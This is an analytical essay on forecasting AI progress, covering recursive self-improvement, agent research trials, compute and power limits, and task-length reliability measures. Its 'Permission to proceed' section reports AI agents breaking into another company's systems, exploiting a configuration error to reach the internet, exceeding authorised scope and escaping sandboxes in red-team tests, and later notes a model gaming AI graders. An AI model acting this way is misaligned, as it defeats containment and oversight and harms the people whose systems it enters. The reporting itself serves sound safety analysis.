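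The rule breaks down for new problems. One that appeared a year ago would have a 91% chance of being solved within ten years, however hard it was. The rule has a similar problem when effort grows rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If effort on a problem had always grown at that pace, the total effort so far would double within a year, and the rule would give every such problem at least an even chance of being solved in the next twelve months. But many of the new researchers will try the same things as the old ones.

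Forecasters usually have other evidence too. A partial result or a new instrument should raise the estimate, and a proof that the usual approach cannot work should lower it. Some obstacles in AI have fallen much sooner than experts expected, so a low estimate from this rule doesn't justify a confident "not before 2050".

### Could AI find the missing ideas itself?

Many people in AI would object that past waiting times will soon be irrelevant because AI systems will do the research. Their best examples come from mathematics. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, all produced by AI. If these results hold up, AI has already had ideas of the kind whose timing Armstrong and colleagues considered so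 hard to predict. However, a computer can check a formal proof, which gives an AI system quick and reliable feedback, whereas someone who proposes a new way for robots to learn has to build it and try it.

Another argument supports the objection. Genewein and colleagues write that developers have become much more efficient at training AI largely through many small changes that add up rather than a few breakthroughs. If so, AI that is only good at grind could still advance AI research a long way. They also expect frictions to slow this process at some point, but say nobody knows when.

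Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this acceleration, because each new improvement may be harder to find than the last.

In their model, the loop sustains an acceleration if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

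(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1

Each quantity is roughly the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. For the return to research, they compare the growth of research effort with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training a system to a given level takes less computing. They assume both triple each year, so the return is 1.

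They measure the gain from better algorithms with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points. They know least about the remaining quantity, how much a better AI adds to research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

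The actual figure may be around 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a 9% gain for each of those 16 points compounds to about four times. 0.09 times 6.5 is a little under 0.6, well short of 1.

I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%, which comes from a calculation that Cunningham and colleagues call very rough. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey they cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would reduce the 9% to between 2% and 4%. But the 15% threshold could also be too high. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and one estimate they cite is tenfold. With that number and everything else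 unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce the idea a forecaster is waiting for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve quickly at tasks with fast, automatic scoring and slowly at others. Progress on algorithms could also come in spurts. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If AI eliminates nearly all the computing one of them needs, training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other. On the other hand, a narrow system might happen to find a learning method that works everywhere.

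### What happens when agents get an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the missing step more directly. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model access, and additional computing for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

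The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents used less than half of their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

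Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. There was also no human comparison, and a good researcher with six days might have been rejected too, since the authors had spent months on their questions. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on steadily improving a known score.

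Kirgis and colleagues mention two other AI-written papers that passed peer review, one at a conference workshop and the other, with some human help, at a main conference. They give these acceptances less weight because conference reviewing is erratic and a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

### The companies' own figures

AI companies can see much more of their own research than outsiders can, and some of their figures point to rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues report several of them:

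- Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity. People can misjudge their own speed, and being faster at individual tasks doesn't speed up a project by the same amount if it is waiting for experiments to finish.
- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This is a count of output, and says little about whether the extra code led to better research.
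- When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers on research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This is closer to measuring judgement, but making a better decision within a project is easier than realising that the project needs a new idea.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company clearly finds them useful. But this is a measure of spending, and the share may have started very small.

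OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention this contribution. None of these figures measures how often AI came up with an idea the researchers didn't have.

Saying "AI will solve it" therefore adds a gating condition to a prediction: AI systems must be able to do original research in that field. They seem close to demonstrating this for the engineering part of AI research. For open-ended questions, Kirgis and colleagues have measured a starting point but not yet a rate of improvement. They plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers.

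A forecaster could also decide now what would change her mind. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that anyone expecting slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Using that trigger requires an agreed way to measure the share, which they want the leading companies to develop because outsiders can only guess how much has been automated.

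## Which inputs and permissions does AI progress depend on?

Even an AI system that could do original research would need chips and electricity for its experiments, and a company willing to let it continue. Forecasters can measure most of these conditions better than how close anyone is to a new idea, so a prediction that relies on them should include numbers.

The most commonly quantified input is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024 by the research institute Epoch AI, examines whether developers could keep making their largest training runs about four times larger every year until 2030. It treats four possible limits separately. For each one, it projects what would be available in 2030 and calculates the largest run that a single company could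 complete in two to nine months.

| Limit | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, drawn from many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Signal delays between chips | Not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

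The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of computing capacity. A token is a word or part of a word. Signal delays limit training because each step has to wait for the one before it, so adding chips eventually stops helping.

A training run needs all of these at once, so the tightest limit determines its size:

largest run = min(electricity limit, chip limit, data limit, delay limit)

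Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the tightest limit and chips the next. The existing trend leads to the same figure, since the largest runs in 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations and growing fourfold a year for six years multiplies that by about 4,100. The study therefore found that the limits allow the trend to continue until 2030, but it did not show that 2 × 10²⁹ is the most they allow.

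Epoch AI's estimates left little spare electricity for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, took 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times as many operations, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected American data centres to have 90 gigawatts by 2030, including 30 for AI. If one company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have about 8 gigawatts.

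### Chips and electricity since 2024

The chip forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make 30% to 100% more AI chips each year and the chips to get 44% faster annually, which implies that new computing capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

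A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI counts about that many, 20.2 million, sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027, and a company with a fifth of them would then have enough for the run.

The study expected packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, to hold chipmakers back more than making the silicon itself. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026, and forecasts had output or demand growing by 45% to 60% a year. Manufacturers can make more by converting production lines for ordinary memory, as they did that year, but this leaves less for phones and PCs. Finished processors waiting for memory would be a clear sign that memory supply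 had begun to limit AI chip production.

Power is harder to assess. The electricity needed for a leading training run has been more than doubling every year, and Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the time, Epoch AI put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts. By July 2026 AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a shortage of electricity has not stopped the expansion yet.

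Delays in getting power may be a bigger problem than its cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power for a training run would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. But new transmission lines typically took about ten years, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive. A developer can avoid some of these delays by building a gas or solar plant next to the data centre, which takes under two years, or by spreading one run across several sites.

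Outsiders can track the size of the largest data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest in mid-2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, then expects two sites more than three times as large to open by January 2028. Because Epoch AI predicted this pause, the lack of a new record in early 2027 wouldn't show that power has run out. It would be much stronger evidence of a power shortage if those two sites were still unfinished at the end of 2028.

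### Training data

Developers can order more chips, but people write new text slowly. The study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest known training sets of 2024. The usual rule is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so 30 times as much data supports 30 × 30, or 900, times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, developers need about twice as much data each year and would run out of fresh web text in about five years, around 2029.

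*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives a more pessimistic projection, in which a leading model in 2028 will have a 4.5-fold shortfall in data.

Images and video could roughly triple the supply, and AI systems can also write training data for their successors. Epoch AI calculated that generating good enough text might take as much compute as training on it, which would double the total. When compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling costs about five months, so this would be a small price if it worked. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI left it out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could also learn from their own interactions in simulations and the real world. (Robots need records of physical movement, which raises a separate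 problem.)

If data had begun to bind, models would probably keep improving at tasks with checkable answers while stalling at others.

### Money

Epoch AI expected a cluster for the 2030 run to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but its study mostly did not consider whether anyone would pay for one. Anthropic's computing bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's bill to about $2.5 trillion a year, or 4% of what the world pays its workers.

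The companies building data centres are running out of their own cash to pay for them. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations in the third quarter. They and other companies have been borrowing to cover the gap. Világgazdaság's Hungarian market report *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (December 2026) puts AI-related debt issued that year at more than $500 billion.

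Lenders have started to distinguish between borrowers. Over three months, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of lending rose by 1.8 percentage points for Oracle and 5.6 for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Világgazdaság also cites a report that OpenAI may burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, although its expected revenue has risen to $35 billion. Money is tighter for companies that depend on outside funding. If a company cancelled a data centre that already had chips and power, that would show money had become the tightest limit.

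Progress wouldn't stop if spending levelled off. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, into three factors:

2.5 (investment) × 1.5 (better hardware) × 3 (better algorithms) ≈ 11 times a year

Without growth in investment, the other two would still give 4.5 times a year, though that is probably too optimistic because finding better algorithms also takes compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers use a lot of their compute for experiments before they commit to an expensive run.

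### When could the largest feasible run happen?

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ from there requires a 400-fold increase:

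years needed = log(400) / log(5) ≈ 3.7

Counting from July 2025, that gives the spring of 2029. The date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3.3 | Late 2028 |
| 5-fold | 3.7 | Spring 2029 |
| 4-fold | 4.3 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5-fold, the rate for new chips | 6.5 | Early 2032 |

The upper end of the electricity estimate, 2 × 10³⁰, would add another 1.4 years of fivefold growth.

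Outsiders can't check directly whether developers are still on this path, because the closed developers have published no compute figures for their 2026 models, a gap Costa's audit also found. Instead, people estimate how much compute a company could have used. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that a company devotes 300 megawatts to one run. That powers about 200,000 H100 chips, which can do 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. Running them for three months at 40% of capacity gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. The post's guess for Anthropic's Mythos is about 10²⁷.

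Another calculation gives a similar result. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. Over three months, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations.

If these guesses are right, the 2024 study's projection is on track. Growth of fourfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ in 2024 gives 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026, slightly below the guesses. Growth of fivefold a year from 1.3 × 10²⁷ in mid-2026 reaches 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2029, so the projected date hardly changes.

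But the guesses show what a company could have done, which may differ a lot from what it did. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic gave a rough training cost, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. That ninefold spread equals 1.4 years of growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of the compute that five developers use for research, training and serving customers. They help with each developer's total, but don't show how much went into any one model.

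The forecaster must also explain what the extra compute will achieve. Transformer points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### What happens after the limit

Fivefold annual growth from 2 × 10²⁹ operations in spring 2029 would require a run of about 2 × 10³³ by the start of 2035, at least ten times the upper end of every range Epoch AI gave for 2030. Those limits will rise, but a forecaster who extends the curve to 2035 needs to say how fast.

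Training compute has been growing about twice as fast each year as the supply of new chips. Developers have made up the difference partly by running their chips for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers have also put more chips into each run. A run on 200,000 H100s would use about 1% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that one run could get at most 26% of the supply, and if the share doubled every year, it would reach that limit in under five years. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless the chips ran for longer or did more work per second.

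*Slowdown After 2028*, another forum analysis, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Repeating the scaling of roughly the first six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. The post argues that if the models of about 2030 lack crucial capabilities, and current methods of training models to reason don't produce general new abilities, those capabilities could be decades away.

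A simple model shows what slower growth does to time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months while compute grows fivefold a year, and that nothing except compute affects it. A milestone that requires eight more doublings is four years away. Now suppose that compute growth slows after two years, with four doublings still to go:

- If growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, each doubling takes about 10.5 months, and the milestone arrives after 5.5 years.
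- If growth becomes three to four times slower, each doubling takes 18 to 24 months, and the milestone arrives after eight to ten years.

A milestone only four doublings away would arrive on time in every case. Two forecasters can therefore agree about 2028 but differ by many years about a harder milestone, only because they have different expectations for chip factories and power stations.

The model leaves out algorithms, which would keep improving to some extent. AI that speeds up its own development could offset the slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A forecaster who extends a compute trend should therefore give the year when the growth rate changes, the new rate, and the share of progress that comes from algorithms.

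### Permission to proceed

All these calculations assume that developers will train and release the most capable systems they can. In 2026 they repeatedly chose not to.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. The tighter security requirements caused what the company called significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20%.

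In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since released a successor, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

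On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards first and would extend the delay if they weren't ready. No incident prompted the pause, and smaller-scale research has continued.

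These delays are short. When compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks, far less than the uncertainty about power or chips. Permission is still a gating condition, because a developer that never gets it never reaches the milestone.

Permission may also depend on solving problems harder than building power stations. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them. If a company refuses to proceed without secure containment and nobody knows how to contain its next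 model, its permission depends on an intractable problem.

Forecasters have begun to take this into account. The 2024 study covered only technical feasibility, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes its dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is clear, but a reader who drops it will expect the milestone too early.

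The wording of a milestone determines whose permission it needs. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra existed and OpenAI could test it, but the public could not use it. A prediction that such a model would exist by then came true, but one that required public access did not. Amodei has proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model. Under such a law, even a prediction about the models a company has internally would depend partly on the government.

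Long pauses in AI development may be more likely than competition between developers suggests. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace on a single day in September. Investors may not object much to a slowdown. Only 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság, which argues that slower development could improve profits.

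If the milestone is that any developer in the world builds a certain system, developers outside the US could still reach it during an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They also have less computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So a forecaster can't assume that a system delayed in the US would appear in China seven months later.

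## Which abilities do AI systems still lack for whole jobs?

A developer with enough chips, electricity and permission still has to build a system that can do the job. People who doubt early dates often name one of four missing abilities: reliability over long tasks, judgement when answers can't be checked automatically, learning on the job, and learning from few examples. Reliability is the best measured of these.

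### Reliability and the half-life model

The figure usually cited is METR's 50% time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode with a METR researcher, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a skilled person, not how long the system can keep working.

Few employers would hand five-hour tasks to someone who fails at half of them, so a prediction about a whole job needs a higher success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to convert one rate into another. Suppose an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon, T, is its half-life:

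success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, failing any step fails the task, and agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also say current systems are weak at recovering from basic errors in longer workflows.

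To find the 80% horizon, set the success rate to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = T × log(0.8) / log(0.5) ≈ 0.32T

By the same method, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of T and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The table compares the 80% prediction with METR's measurements for three systems. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for GPT-5 come from the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks.

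| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The model fits the oldest system fairly well and the newest badly. At 27 minutes, it predicts a 94% success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, but the measured rate was 80%.

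A forecast that names only the 50% horizon hides slower progress at 80% reliability. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Suppose a job consists of 289-minute tasks, the employer wants 80% success, and every horizon doubles every four months. Reaching an 80% horizon of 289 minutes would take 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months, from the predicted 93 minutes, but 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months, from the measured 27 minutes.

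The dates spread further apart if the employer wants a 99% success rate. The half-life model puts Claude Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about four minutes, and at the same pace it would take two years to reach 289 minutes. METR's log-logistic curve, drawn through the two measured points, gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which extends the wait to almost four years. The seven-second figure should not be taken literally, but the same measurements support both dates.

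Three systems are also too few to show that the 80% horizon is falling behind. Kwa, West and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that over a longer series of systems the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%. They could not confidently measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%. The 27-minute horizon was also soon surpassed. The METR chart in Ramez Naam's sceptical analysis *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours for 80% success in early 2026.

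### Random failures or impossible tasks?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. He accepted the result of another researcher, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that every system's risk of failure appeared to fall as a task went on. This implies that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Ord noted that the new curve gives 99% horizons one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does, and that we can't tell from the data which is right.

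Another explanation requires no change in risk during a task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy ones that the system always completes, and the other half are hard ones on which it has a constant half-life of 37 minutes. At 27 minutes, it completes all of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. At 289 minutes, it completes all of the easy tasks but almost none of the hard ones, or about 50% overall, so both rates match the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

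*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this point. A horizon curve mixes how the risk of failure changes within a task with how tasks differ from each other, and no curve of the kind METR fits can rule out a risk that rises as the task goes on.

Whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks affects predictions of when AI will be able to do a whole job. If the failures are random, a company can run the agent several times and keep an attempt that passes a check. If the agent always fails at certain tasks, running it again doesn't help, and AI can't do the whole job until developers solve whatever problem those tasks have in common.

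Repeated runs help to separate failures tied to particular tasks from random ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), cited by Zhao, found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that the task length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, which is based on single runs. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and failures occurred at a constant rate. A good part of the unreliability therefore seems to come from particular tasks, although random failure remains common.

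Zhao's own test is less conclusive. He found no system for which the repeated runs clearly showed a falling risk. For five of the strongest systems in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising one. But in the newer data, that pattern disappears among tasks whose length METR measured by timing people. Zhao's analysis is a single-author preprint, and AI tools did much of the mathematics. It also treats a ten-minute task as if it were the first ten minutes of a longer one. Testing that assumption would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

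### METR's newest readings

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

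An AI system with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour working week would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours under the half-life model, or less than 4 hours if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. Anyone basing a prediction on the 40-hour figure should state which ratio they assume.

METR's measure also relies partly on estimates of how long tasks take people. Its update includes tasks with estimated human times, some far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the earlier set of 228 tasks, METR used an expert's estimate for 29% because too few people had completed them or the timings were unusable, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

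The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in METR's chart came from this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and the steady rise in difficulty above 30 minutes gives some support to extending the recent trend, at least over the task lengths METR has tested.

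### Real tasks inside AI companies

Success rates are much lower on everyday work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore below about four hours, while results on METR's tasks suggest a horizon of a working week.

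In OpenAI's earlier data, for January to July, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. An agent that succeeds with help may be very useful, but it doesn't meet a milestone that requires doing a whole job without supervision.

Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He extrapolates METR's measure to current systems and gets 80% horizons 41 and 33 times longer. These ratios are rough because he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and because METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster, which could explain much of the gap, but probably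 not all of it.

Naam also argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. But agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at such low success rates more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming dependable on short ones.

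Sarma and colleagues also suggest revising late dates once AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. A three-week project is 1.6 doublings beyond a working week, or about six months away at the pace Faisal reports. Judging by OpenAI's internal tasks, it looks much further away. The condition needs a success rate and a source of projects before anyone can tell whether AI has met it.

### Judgement without an answer key

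Judgement, in this debate, means choosing well when nobody can check the choice automatically, or can't check it until much later. The standard example is picking a research direction. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in programming and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check. Any date for automating AI research or most management jobs depends on the answer.

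METR's November update included two tests of this ability. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the rejected papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where agents did the engineering but chose their methods on weak evidence. METR (2026) also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, so repeating such tests could eventually show how fast models improve. The evaluation-design test can't show this until some attempts score above zero.

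Some users see a similar weakness. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, as we might expect from training on automatic scores. This evidence is anecdotal and concerns one model.

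OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Code is usually easier to test than a decision about whether a training run is going well, so AI's success seems to depend on more than whether a computer can check the work. Familiarity with the company's own systems may matter as much.

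Progress may continue even if AI systems lack judgement, which is an argument against treating judgement as a gate. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, and foresaw nothing that would greatly slow progress in the next 12 months. Researchers at Anthropic mostly use the models as assistants, so people still supply much of the judgement.

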